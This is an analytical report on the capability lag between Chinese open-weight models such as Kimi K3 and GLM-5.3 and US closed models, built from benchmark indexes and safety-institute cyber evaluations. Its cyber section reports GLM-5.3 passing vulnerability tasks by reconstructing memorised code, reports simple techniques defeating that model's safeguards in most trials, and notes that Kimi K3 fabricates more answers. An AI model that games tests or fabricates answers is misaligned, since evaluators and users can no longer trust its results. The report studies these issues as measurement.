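For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released with open weights on 20 April 2026, scored 151.60 on the ECI in Epoch AI's published data up to late May. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the first closed model to reach that score. The previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, scored slightly lower than Kimi K2.6.

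| Method | Closed model | Released | ECI | Lag of Kimi K2.6 at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest above | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 | 5.0 months |
| Straight line between the two | – | – | 151.60 | 5.8 months |
| Nearest below | GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.21 | 6.4 months |

The choice of rule changes the lag here by almost a month and a half, and the date of measurement matters about as much. Kimi K2.6 was still the highest-scoring open model in Epoch's data on 28 May, but by then its nearest-above lag had grown from 5.0 to 6.3 months. The lag grows by one day every day until a stronger open model comes out, when it drops. Calculating it on the day an open model launches therefore gives the smallest figure for that model.

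### How uncertain is a lag based on ECI scores?

Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6 a score interval from 148.44 to 159.28. At the low end, the lag would be 8.4 months, because GPT-5 would have matched Kimi K2.6 on 7 August 2025. At the high end, there would be no lag, because Kimi K2.6 would have been ahead of every closed model in the index at the time, including GPT-5.4 Pro at 157.73.

This range, from eight months to nothing, overstates the uncertainty because it shifts Kimi K2.6's score while holding every other model's fixed, although much of the error is common to all of them. The shared error shows in the similar shapes of their intervals. Kimi K2.6's extends 7.7 points above the central estimate and 3.2 below it, Gemini 3 Pro's extends 7.9 above and 2.7 below, and GPT-5.4 Pro's has almost the same shape. If the hardest benchmarks are harder than Epoch estimates, all the models that do well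 on them should have higher scores. In that case Kimi K2.6 might be at 159, but Gemini 3 Pro would probably be at about 161.

Epoch handles this with a paired bootstrap. It draws a random sample from its benchmark results, in which some results appear more than once and others not at all, and refits the whole index. It repeats this many times and counts how often one model scores higher than another in the same refit, so an error that raises both models' scores cancels out.

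### Epoch AI's two averages

Epoch AI has published two estimates of the average lag. In October 2025, it found that open-weight models had trailed by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, which it rounded to three. The 90% confidence interval was 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average score gap was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14.

The gap varied a lot around that average. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4. In the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and there was no gap until OpenAI released o1-mini in September.

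The newer study covers 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than it. The gap averaged four months and 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models fell further behind. Four months is well inside the older study's interval, and the two studies average differently. The newer study averages over days, while the older one averaged over capability levels and could include only those that both groups had reached. This left out the levels that only frontier models had reached, where the lag was still growing.

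"Not significantly better" is also a generous standard. An open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in 5% of the refits. If Epoch had required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag would have been six months.

The four-month gap is shorter than the 8-point gap would suggest. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the highest ECI score rose by 9.35 points in 8.5 months, or about 1.1 points a month. At that rate, 8 points would take more than seven months. The two estimates differ because only the one in months resolves uncertainty in the open models' favor.

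Mozilla's five-point gap on 1 September equals about four and a half months at the same speed, almost exactly the 4.4 months Mozilla calculated from task lengths. The gap is smaller than the 8 points Epoch found for the spring, which suggests that open models gained ground over the summer. Part of the improvement may come from comparing Epoch's five-month average with Mozilla's figure for a single day soon after a strong release.

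Epoch's estimate of four months can't independently confirm Mozilla's 4.4. Epoch's data end seven weeks before Moonshot announced Kimi K3, so its estimate covers a different set of models. The two figures are also close only under Epoch's generous rule, because the stricter version gives six months.

### How the choice of index changes the answer for Kimi K3

scaling01 applied all three methods to Kimi K3 within days of its announcement on 16 July, using both indexes.

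| Method | Artificial Analysis index | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest above | 1.2 months | 4.4 months |
| Nearest below | 1.6 months | 5.3 months |
| Trend lines | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |
| When the trend lines cross | Late 2027 | Never |

On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 scored between Claude Opus 4.8, released 49 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5, released 37 days earlier. On the ECI, it scored between GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. Switching from the Artificial Analysis index to the ECI more than triples the lag under either matching rule and doubles it with trend lines.

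Epoch hadn't published an ECI score for Kimi K3, so scaling01 calculated one from Epoch's first test results and some that Moonshot had reported. The score was 155.5, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. In Epoch's May scores, that falls between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both released on 5 February, so the lag would be 5.3 months under either rule. The score is preliminary and could easily shift by a point, but the lag seems fairly robust.

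Before those results came in, scaling01 had estimated Kimi K3's ECI from its Artificial Analysis score, using the usual relationship between the two indexes. That gave 158.3, almost three points higher than the later estimate. So Kimi K3 did better on Artificial Analysis's tests than its other results suggested. At the frontier's recent rate of progress, the difference equals about two and a half months. Agent tasks and coding dominated the Artificial Analysis index, while the results behind the ECI estimate included research mathematics, where Kimi K3 was weaker.

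The ECI doesn't always give open models a longer lag than the Artificial Analysis index does. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied the nearest-above rule to every open model that had set a new open-weight record on the Artificial Analysis index. The longest lag was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. On the ECI, closed models had first passed DeepSeek-V3's level only about three and a half months before its release, with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. yaroslavvb warns that the Artificial Analysis index, built around today's hard tests, ranks the weakest older models unreliably, which may explain some of the difference. No fixed correction converts a lag on one index into a lag on the other.

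Since that peak, the lag on the Artificial Analysis index has mostly been between two and three and a half months. It was 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June. scaling01's figure of 1.2 months for Kimi K3 would be a new low.

All of these lags count from the day of release. On 1 September, the date of Mozilla's data, the same matches would give Kimi K3 a lag of 2.8 months on the Artificial Analysis index by the nearest-above rule and 5.9 months on the ECI, with Mozilla's 4.4 months between them. A stronger open model released over the summer would have shortened either figure. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz estimated an overall lag of at least four months, with a median of six, which is closer to the ECI results.

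### Looking forward instead of back

The forward-looking lag requires a forecast. scaling01 took as its target Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on 7 April under a special programme and which had an estimated ECI of 161. If Moonshot's models kept improving at their past rate, they would reach 161 on 23 December 2026, 8.6 months after the launch of Mythos Preview (90% interval: 7.1 to 10.6 months). The trend for all Chinese models gave a date of 7 March 2027, a lag of 11 months.

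These figures count from April, when Mythos Preview appeared. When scaling01 was writing in mid-July, the expected wait until 23 December was only a little over five months. The lag also depends on which US model is the target. Claude Fable 5, which the public could buy, came out on 9 June with an ECI of 160. Moonshot's trend line reaches 160 in late November, which would be a forward-looking lag of about five and a half months.

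On Mozilla's trend lines, the forward-looking lag was shorter than the backward-looking one. The ECI trends show the opposite. scaling01 estimated that Moonshot's scores were rising by 13.8 points a year and Anthropic's by 25, or 18.1 without Mythos Preview. If closed models are improving faster, open models will need longer to reach today's frontier than closed models needed to get there from the open models' current level. The two sources therefore disagree about whether open models are catching up, which matters more in the long run than whether the lag is four or five months.

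### How quickly the reading changes

The gap on the Artificial Analysis index changed several times in 2026, partly because of new models and partly because of new versions of the index.

| Date in 2026 | Index version | Closed leader | Leading open-weight model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | 4.0 | GPT-5.2, 51 | GLM-4.7, 42 | 9 |
| 16 June | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3, 44 | 16 |
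| 17 June | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | GLM-5.2, 51 | 9 |
| 17 July | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | Kimi K3, 57 | 3 |
| 1 September | 4.1.1 | Claude Opus 5, 61 | Kimi K3, 58 | 3 |
| Later in September | 4.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, 53 | Kimi K3, 44 | 9 |

The figures for early 2026 come from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. A single release cut the gap from 16 points on 16 June to 9 the next day, if Fable 5 is counted. Anthropic had just withdrawn that model because of the US export order. Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Claude Opus 4.8, with a score of 56, as the best model that customers could use. Measured against Opus 4.8, the gap fell from 12 points to 5.

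Artificial Analysis (2026) had Kimi K3 within three points of Fable 5 by 17 July. Mozilla's September snapshot also shows a three-point gap, but to a newer leading closed model, almost certainly Claude Opus 5. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reported that Opus 5 reached a score of 61 over the summer.

The gap then tripled within the month. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led version 4.3 of Artificial Analysis's index with 53 points each. Kimi K3, which led the open models together with GLM-5.3, scored 44.

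Most of that increase came from the change of index. Claude Opus 5 scored 51 on version 4.3, and its lead over Kimi K3 grew from three points to seven, although neither model had changed. Fable 5's lead grew from two points to six. The newer closed models added only the last two of the nine points. Versions 4.2 and 4.3 added harder tests of office work and command-line tasks, and raised the share of tests with private questions or answers. If the new tests are closer to real work, as Artificial Analysis intended, the three-point gap that Mozilla reported already understated how far open models trailed.

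Nine points on version 4.3 can't be compared with nine points on version 4.0, and neither measures the gap in months. A gap in points can triple while the gap in months stays the same. Even on version 4.3, the nearest-above rule could still match Kimi K3 with Fable 5, which was only 37 days older. The lag at release would be longer only if an earlier closed model also scored at least 44 on the new tests.

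The index changed again in October, when version 5.0 replaced much of its content. Only one of the nine tests in the November version had been in the August index in much the same form. That test, AA-Omniscience, measures factual knowledge and how often a model makes things up, and it accounts for 15% of the total. The Artificial Analysis scores that Mozilla used therefore don't show where a model stands on the present index unless the model has also been run on the new tests.

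Closed developers have also released stronger models since September. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Claude Fable 5.2. Kimi K3.1 Pro can't shorten the open-weight lag until Moonshot publishes the weights, however well it scores.

Kimi K3 sets an upper limit on the lag at the end of the year. If it were still the best downloadable model on 5 December, its ECI lag would have grown to between nine and ten months, counting from the same two closed models as in July. Any stronger open-weight release since July would reduce the lag, and one that matched Fable 5's ECI of 160 would reduce it to about six months.

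## Where Chinese open models match US models and where they fall short

The lag of about four months is an average. The best Chinese open-weight models match or beat US models at some kinds of work and trail them by more than half a year at others. Mozilla sorts the work into three groups, which it calls parity, contested and a closed edge, mainly by comparing Kimi K3 with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The grouping is reasonable, but it is based on score gaps rather than time lags.

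### Building web pages

Kimi K3's clearest lead is in front-end coding, the building of the parts of a website that users see. On Frontend Code Arena, from the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, developers compare two pages without knowing which model built which, and vote for the better one. Kimi K3 debuted in first place with an Elo rating of 1,679 and led in six of seven categories. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* lists Fable 5 at 1,634.

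A rating difference of d points can be converted into an expected win rate:

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With a difference of 45 points, voters would be expected to prefer Kimi K3's page to Fable 5's 56% of the time, a real but modest lead. The votes are independent of Moonshot, but they are weak evidence about whether the code behind a page would be easy to maintain.

Kimi K3 also does well at writing GPU kernels, the small programs that determine how efficiently an AI chip is used. scaling01 places it at the frontier with Fable 5 on KernelBench, a test of this skill. The *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* describes Moonshot AI's own trial, which gave each model up to 24 hours to speed up four kernels. Kimi K3 was competitive with Fable 5 and well ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol.

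### Agent work in a terminal and on real code

Mozilla's contested group covers work that models do as agents, taking many steps with software tools. The scores below come from *Kimi K3*, the model card Moonshot AI published with the model's weights.

| Test | Kind of task | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tasks in a computer's command line | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 |
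| ProgramBench | Writing programs | 77.8 | 76.8 | 77.6 |
| BrowseComp | Research on the web | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| SpreadsheetBench 2 | Work in spreadsheets | 34.8 | 34.7 | 32.4 |
| FrontierSWE | Real software-engineering tickets | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 |

Mozilla counts ProgramBench, SpreadsheetBench 2 and BrowseComp as wins for Kimi K3, but they are better described as ties because the margins over the better closed model are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.8 points. The BrowseComp lead also depends on condensing the model's working material once it passes 300,000 tokens. Without this step, Kimi K3 scored 90.4, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol.

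The half-point difference on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is equally uninformative. Moonshot tested Kimi K3 in its own harness, Kimi Code, and took the other scores from OpenAI and Artificial Analysis, which used different harnesses. The test is also too easy to separate the leading models. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai's newer model GLM-5.3 scored 88.2 on version 2.1 but 28.3 on version 3.0.

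FrontierSWE separates the models more clearly. Moonshot ran Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol itself, and took Fable 5's result from the benchmark's organisers. Moonshot calls the figures dominance scores, which appear to rank models against one another, so Kimi K3's score of 81.2 is probably not the percentage of tickets it resolved. Mozilla reports only the loss to Fable 5, but Kimi K3 also finished ten points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol.

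One independent result in this area favours Kimi K3. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that the model led all others with 53% on AutomationBench-AA, Artificial Analysis's test of automated workflows across business software.

### Professional knowledge work

GDPval-AA v2 consists of tasks common in finance, healthcare, law and other professional fields. Artificial Analysis runs the benchmark, compares the models' work in pairs and calculates Elo ratings. In its first results, reported in The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*, Fable 5 scored 1,760 and Kimi K3 scored 1,668. Mozilla cites this 92-point gap as the largest Elo difference on any benchmark the two models share.

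A 92-point lead gives Fable 5 an expected win rate of 63% under the formula above, so Kimi K3's work would still be preferred in more than a third of the comparisons. The gap had narrowed by 23 July, when Artificial Analysis had Fable 5 at 1,747 and Kimi K3 at 1,686. That 61-point lead gives Fable 5 an expected win rate of 59%. Mozilla's September edition still used the earlier 92-point gap.

Kimi K3 was a little over one month behind at release, by the nearest-above rule, in the field that Mozilla presents as the clearest closed lead. Fable 5, which came out 37 days before Kimi K3, was the first closed model on Moonshot AI's card to score above it. The closed models on the card that came out before Fable 5 scored well below Kimi K3, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 1,593 and GPT-5.5 at 1,491.

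Other tests of professional work suggest that the lead belongs to Fable 5 more than to closed models in general. Moonshot took the scores below from two testing firms, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (Elo) | 1,548 | 1,583 | 1,495 |
| Harvey Lab-AA | 94.6 | 93.6 | 87.2 |
| CorpFin v2 | 71.6 | 71.8 | 64.4 |
| Finance Agent v2 | 54.4 | 56.3 | 53.8 |
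| Legal Research Bench | 44.2 | 49.5 | 48.1 |

Kimi K3 beats GPT-5.6 Sol on four of the five and Fable 5 on one. Its weakest result is in legal research, where it trails both models. On AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis rated Kimi K3's analysis close to Fable 5's, while GPT-5.6 Sol was best at presenting its work.

### Finding facts in very long texts

The widest gap in Mozilla's comparison is in a retrieval test on texts of a million tokens, the length of several long novels. Testers hide several facts in the text and ask the model to find them. Mozilla reports scores of 89% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

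A gap that size matters to anyone who wants to load a large archive or codebase into a model at once. DeepSeek V4-Pro is widely used, but it was no longer the strongest open-weight model by September, so its result doesn't show how far the best ones trail. Kimi K3 also accepts a million tokens. On AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, it scored 74.7, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 73.7 and Fable 5 at 70.0. But AA-LCR uses only about 100,000 tokens per question, and a model that is reliable at that length can still lose track of facts at a million.

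### Research mathematics, science and factual knowledge

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of original math problems, many at research level, with answers that a program can check. In July, scaling01 reported that Kimi K3 still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, in Epoch's early results. Kimi K3 was therefore at least seven months behind the best closed models on FrontierMath, a longer lag than on either of the general indexes.

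Other difficult academic tests show a similar weakness. On Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert-written questions from many fields, Kimi K3 scored 43.5 without tools and Fable 5 scored 53.3. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, Kimi K3 scored 23.4, below GPT-5.6 Sol's 32.3 and even the 27.1 of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April. The gap disappears on GPQA Diamond, the older science test, where all three leading models score between 92 and 95, too close to the maximum to show much difference.

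Kimi K3 answered 46% of questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, up from 33% for Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2.6. The hallucination rate also rose, from 39% to 51%, and The Decoder concludes that Kimi K3 fabricates more answers.

The two changes are compatible because the hallucination rate counts only the questions a model does not get right. It is the share of those on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The published percentages imply the following results for every 100 questions:

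| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 33 | 26 | 41 |
| Kimi K3 | 46 | 28 | 26 |

Subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives about 7 and 18, which matches the overall scores Artificial Analysis published (6 and 18) to within rounding. The number of wrong answers hardly changed. Kimi K3 answers many more questions and gets most of the additional ones right, but it is less likely to decline a question it can't answer correctly. Users who rely on the model to decline such questions are worse off. The comparison is with an older Moonshot model, so it isn't evidence about the gap with US models.

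### What Moonshot's published tests leave out

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3, it published results on 35 benchmarks. scaling01 counted 12 for vision, 12 for agent work, eight for coding and three for reasoning and knowledge. None covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or long texts, and there was no serious test of mathematics. Moonshot also did not report how many tokens the model needs to reach an answer.

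Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 selected tests, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Vision and agent work make up 24 of the tests, so a model strong in both could win most of the comparisons and still be well behind in mathematics. Moonshot itself wrote that Kimi K3's overall performance still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The model card released with the weights covers 45 benchmarks. Moonshot added some that favour Kimi K3, such as AA-LCR, and some that don't, such as CritPt. The card still omits FrontierMath and cybersecurity, where independent testers have found Kimi K3 well behind. These omissions make the model look better, whether or not Moonshot intended that.

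Mozilla's label "mostly vendor-run" applies mainly to the contested group. Independent votes determined the web coding lead, and Artificial Analysis measured the GDPval-AA deficit, but Moonshot produced Kimi K3's Terminal-Bench and FrontierSWE scores and combined results from different harnesses. A developer knows its own harness best, which could give its model an advantage. But the harness made almost no difference in the two cases where Moonshot reports a second one for Kimi K3. On DeepSWE, the model scored 67.5 in Kimi Code and 67.3 in an independent harness on the official leaderboard. On Moonshot's in-house coding test, it scored slightly higher in Anthropic's harness than in Moonshot's own.

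Fallbacks are probably a bigger problem for the comparison with Fable 5, because Anthropic's service passes some requests to a weaker model, apparently when they touch on sensitive subjects such as cybersecurity. Kimi K3 won by 42 to 35 on SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming projects, but Fable 5 hit fallbacks on 35% of the tasks. Kimi K3 also won by 28.3 to 25.7 on Agents' Last Exam, where the organisers marked 40% of Fable 5's tasks as downgraded. These scores are a fair guide to what a customer gets, but they probably understate what Fable 5 can do, which is what a lag in capability should be measured against.

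### Cyber capability

For safety, the length of the lag matters most in cybersecurity, because the skills that help defenders find flaws also help attackers exploit them. The developer of a closed model can monitor its customers, ban some of them or withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer permanently loses these options once the weights are public. Anyone can then remove the safeguards and run a copy unobserved. The lag is roughly how long defenders with access to the best closed models have to prepare.

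On 70 short AISI tasks that each test a specific skill, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models that were four months older. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

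The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. But CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. That puts GLM-5.2 about four months behind in cyber and six months behind overall, so the lag in cyber isn't necessarily longer than the overall lag.

The two institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July, with the US models' system-level safeguards switched off so that refusals would not lower their scores. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 but significantly below the leading US models. On the simulated network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. On ExploitBench,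 which covers 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, which the leading models reached for about half.

A few weeks later, on 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a stronger model for this kind of work, and delayed its public release by about two weeks for security checks, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. In Z.ai's own results, GLM-5.3 matched the best US models at finding vulnerabilities but not at exploiting them. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, where Anthropic's recent Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, but 54.4% on ExploitBench, where Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

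Memorized code may explain some of the parity in finding flaws. The security firm Irregular gave GLM-5.3 open-source code with deliberately added flaws and reviewed its successful runs. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of them. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models, so this doesn't necessarily distort the comparison between open and closed models. In a separate test of multistage attacks, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

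In September, Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it had released only to selected defenders because the model could build complete exploits on its own. The study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), used 100 randomly chosen tasks from an internal benchmark. In the passage Willison quotes, GLM-5.3 achieved a full control-flow hijack in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never achieved one. Such a hijack lets an attacker redirect what a program does next, and is a late step in building an exploit. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference is small enough to be chance.

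Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and the study supports Anthropic's case for restricting models like Z.ai's. But a company that sells closed models has little commercial reason to exaggerate how good a free alternative is. Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never worked against safeguarded Claude models.

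Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, 4.2 months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 scored slightly lower than Mythos Preview, so 4.2 months is probably a little too short an estimate of the lag. The nearest model scoring below GLM-5.3 was Opus 4.6, which failed on all the internal tasks and came out on 5 February, 6.2 months before GLM-5.3. On Anthropic's tests, the lag was therefore between about four and six months.

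In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates a somewhat longer lag for GLM-5.3, using a version of Epoch AI's capability index for cyber tasks. His scale is general, whereas Anthropic's benchmark tests one skill that Z.ai may have trained for.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. If he meant the time China would need to match Mythos Preview, his range would have started in early October, but GLM-5.3 came close almost eight weeks earlier. The lag is 5.6 months, still just under his range, if counted from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff first had access to a version of Mythos Preview. Epoch's estimate falls at the lower end of his range, and none of the 2026 measurements supports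 a lag close to 12 months.

AISI warned in its July comparison that open models might not repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. By August, GLM-5.3 had largely repeated it in exploit development. Defenders in Anthropic's restricted programme had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They had less than five months between Mythos Preview's launch and the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights.

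## What could make the true lag longer or shorter

Most of the known sources of error make Chinese models look closer to the frontier than they are. These errors overlap, so adding up their effects would overcorrect.

### Models that developers keep in-house

Mozilla and Epoch AI compare models that the public can use, but a developer has a finished model for some time before releasing it. In the well-documented case of Claude Mythos Preview, according to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had a version from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the restricted launch on 7 April, and the public had to wait until 9 June for Claude Fable 5, which is about as capable. For those three and a half months, only Anthropic and later a few partners could use a model this capable.

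Mythos Preview's lead looks similar when measured in ECI points. On 24 February, the best public model in Epoch AI's data was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with an ECI of 156.6. The analyst scaling01 estimates Mythos Preview's ECI at 161, which is 4.4 points higher. At its recent pace, the frontier takes about four months to rise that much. The lead was smaller if the February version of Mythos Preview was weaker than the one Anthropic later announced, which is possible.

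Mozilla's 4.4 months is a backward-looking lag, so it would be a mistake to add three and a half months to it. On the ECI, Kimi K3 is level with two models released on 5 February, before Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview. Counting the time those two models spent in-house would lengthen the lag, but that time is unknown. If it was six weeks, Kimi K3's ECI lag at launch would rise from 5.3 months to 6.7. In-house time affects the forward-looking lag more directly, because that lag starts from the strongest US model. scaling01 expected Moonshot to need 8.6 months from April to match Mythos Preview, or ten months counted from February.

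Chinese developers also have models in-house before release, so only the difference between US and Chinese release delays affects the lag. Chinese developers seem to release their models sooner. Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *On Kimi K3* that DeepSeek released R1 as soon as it could and left known problems for a later update. In 2026, Moonshot planned 11 days between announcing Kimi K3 and publishing its weights, and Z.ai planned about two weeks for GLM-5.3. scaling01 thinks that more thorough safety testing by US companies could add a month to the gap. Adding one to two months seems reasonable for ordinary releases, with more for a model like Mythos Preview that its developer considers too dangerous to sell widely.

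A Chinese company could also keep its best model closed permanently, which would make the open-weight lag longer than the lag between the two countries. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026), an analysis of whether followers can stay close to the frontier, reported signs that Alibaba was moving in this direction. By May, this had made little difference at the top. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, sold only through an API, had an ECI of 149.1, below the downloadable Kimi K2.6 at 151.6.

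Epoch AI cautions that the richest companies could reserve their most powerful models for themselves or for chosen customers. Its index can't correct for this because it relies on test results. Epoch's published table lists one unreleased Google DeepMind system, without a score.

In July, scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were already holding back their best models because of legal uncertainty about releasing systems with dangerous capabilities. scaling01 expected that releasing GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1 would end any talk of China catching up. Both models were out by 11 September, and they led Fable 5 by three points on version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index, a real gain but a smaller one than scaling01 had expected.

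### Fallbacks and effort settings

Mozilla notes that the scores for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are for "deployed systems with fallbacks", so those scores include answers from weaker substitute models.

The size of the effect depends on how often it happens and how much worse the substitute is. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 scored 25.7 with 40% of its tasks downgraded, and Kimi K3 scored 28.3. Suppose that the score is an average over tasks, that the downgraded tasks were no harder than the others, and that the weaker model did all the work on them. If Fable 5 alone would score x and the substitute scored f, then

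0.6x + 0.4f = 25.7

and x is above 28.3 whenever f is below about 22. A substitute only six or seven points weaker would be enough to reverse the result. To reverse Kimi K3's seven-point win on SWE-Marathon in the same way, the substitute would have to be roughly half as good as Fable 5. That is less plausible, so Kimi K3's win there is probably real.

Fallbacks may have made the two-point gap between Fable 5 and Kimi K3 in the Artificial Analysis index somewhat too small, but it is unclear how often they occurred. The 4.4-month estimate probably depends very little on fallbacks. Mozilla calculated it from METR's task lengths, and the scarcity of recent open models in that data is a much bigger problem.

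Effort settings may also make Kimi K3 look better than it is. Users can choose how long a reasoning model works on a problem before it answers. thezvi points out that all of Kimi K3's benchmark scores are at maximum effort, typically with far more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol use on similar tests. But developers and testers often run closed models at their highest settings too. Fable 5.1's score on the Artificial Analysis index, for example, is for its highest effort setting, according to Tom's Hardware. The comparison is therefore fair as a measure of what each model can do at its best. With an equal token allowance, Kimi K3 would probably fall further behind, but there is no good estimate of how far. Epoch's published scores can't provide one, because Epoch gives every setting of a model the same ECI.

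scaling01 makes a similar point about size. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, while Claude Opus 4.8, which it often beats, probably has about 1.5 trillion. If the US company needed a much smaller model to get nearly the same result, its methods may be further ahead than the scores suggest. The size of Opus 4.8 is an inference from a remark by the head of the coding company Cursor, not a published figure.

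Neutral test conditions don't always lengthen the measured lag. Tom's Hardware reports that the testing firm Vals AI ran every model on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in the same harness. GLM-5.2 finished within a point of Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. A developer's choice of harness therefore can't explain why open models do so well on that test, though familiarity with the test could.

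### Do Chinese models do better on tests than in use?

Critics accuse Chinese developers of "benchmaxxing", or training models to score well on popular tests at the expense of general usefulness. Developers can do this without cheating, because they can see what the tests measure and build thousands of similar exercises to train on.

Moonshot admitted that Kimi K3 has "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in an announcement quoted in MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. Max Weinbach, an analyst at Creative Strategies, told MarketWatch that the GPT-5.6 models were better at citing their sources and somewhat less prone to making things up. A commenter on *On Kimi K3* predicted that the model would fall short of Claude Opus on agent tasks for which Moonshot couldn't train it comprehensively.

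Tests that developers couldn't prepare for, or had little reason to, give better evidence. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a September 2026 test in which models reason about furniture assembly using 60 photos from three IKEA builds. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months. Kimi K3 trailed by a similar amount on FrontierMath, and its score fell relative to Claude Opus 5's when Artificial Analysis added harder tests and more private questions in September.

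GLM-5.2's lag was more than two months longer in CAISI's overall assessment than on the Artificial Analysis index. Kimi K3's lag was about two and a half months longer in scaling01's ECI estimate than on the same index. Popular tests therefore seem to understate the lag of the best Chinese models by two to three months.

Some of that has causes other than tuning. Visual reasoning and research mathematics may be harder for these models, and a new test may not represent what most customers need. Kimi K3's lead in web design is based on developers' votes on pages they had asked for, and a company cannot easily prepare for those votes by studying a fixed set of questions. US companies also train for popular benchmarks, so tuning makes the true lag longer than the measured one only to the extent that Chinese companies do more of it, which no one has measured directly.

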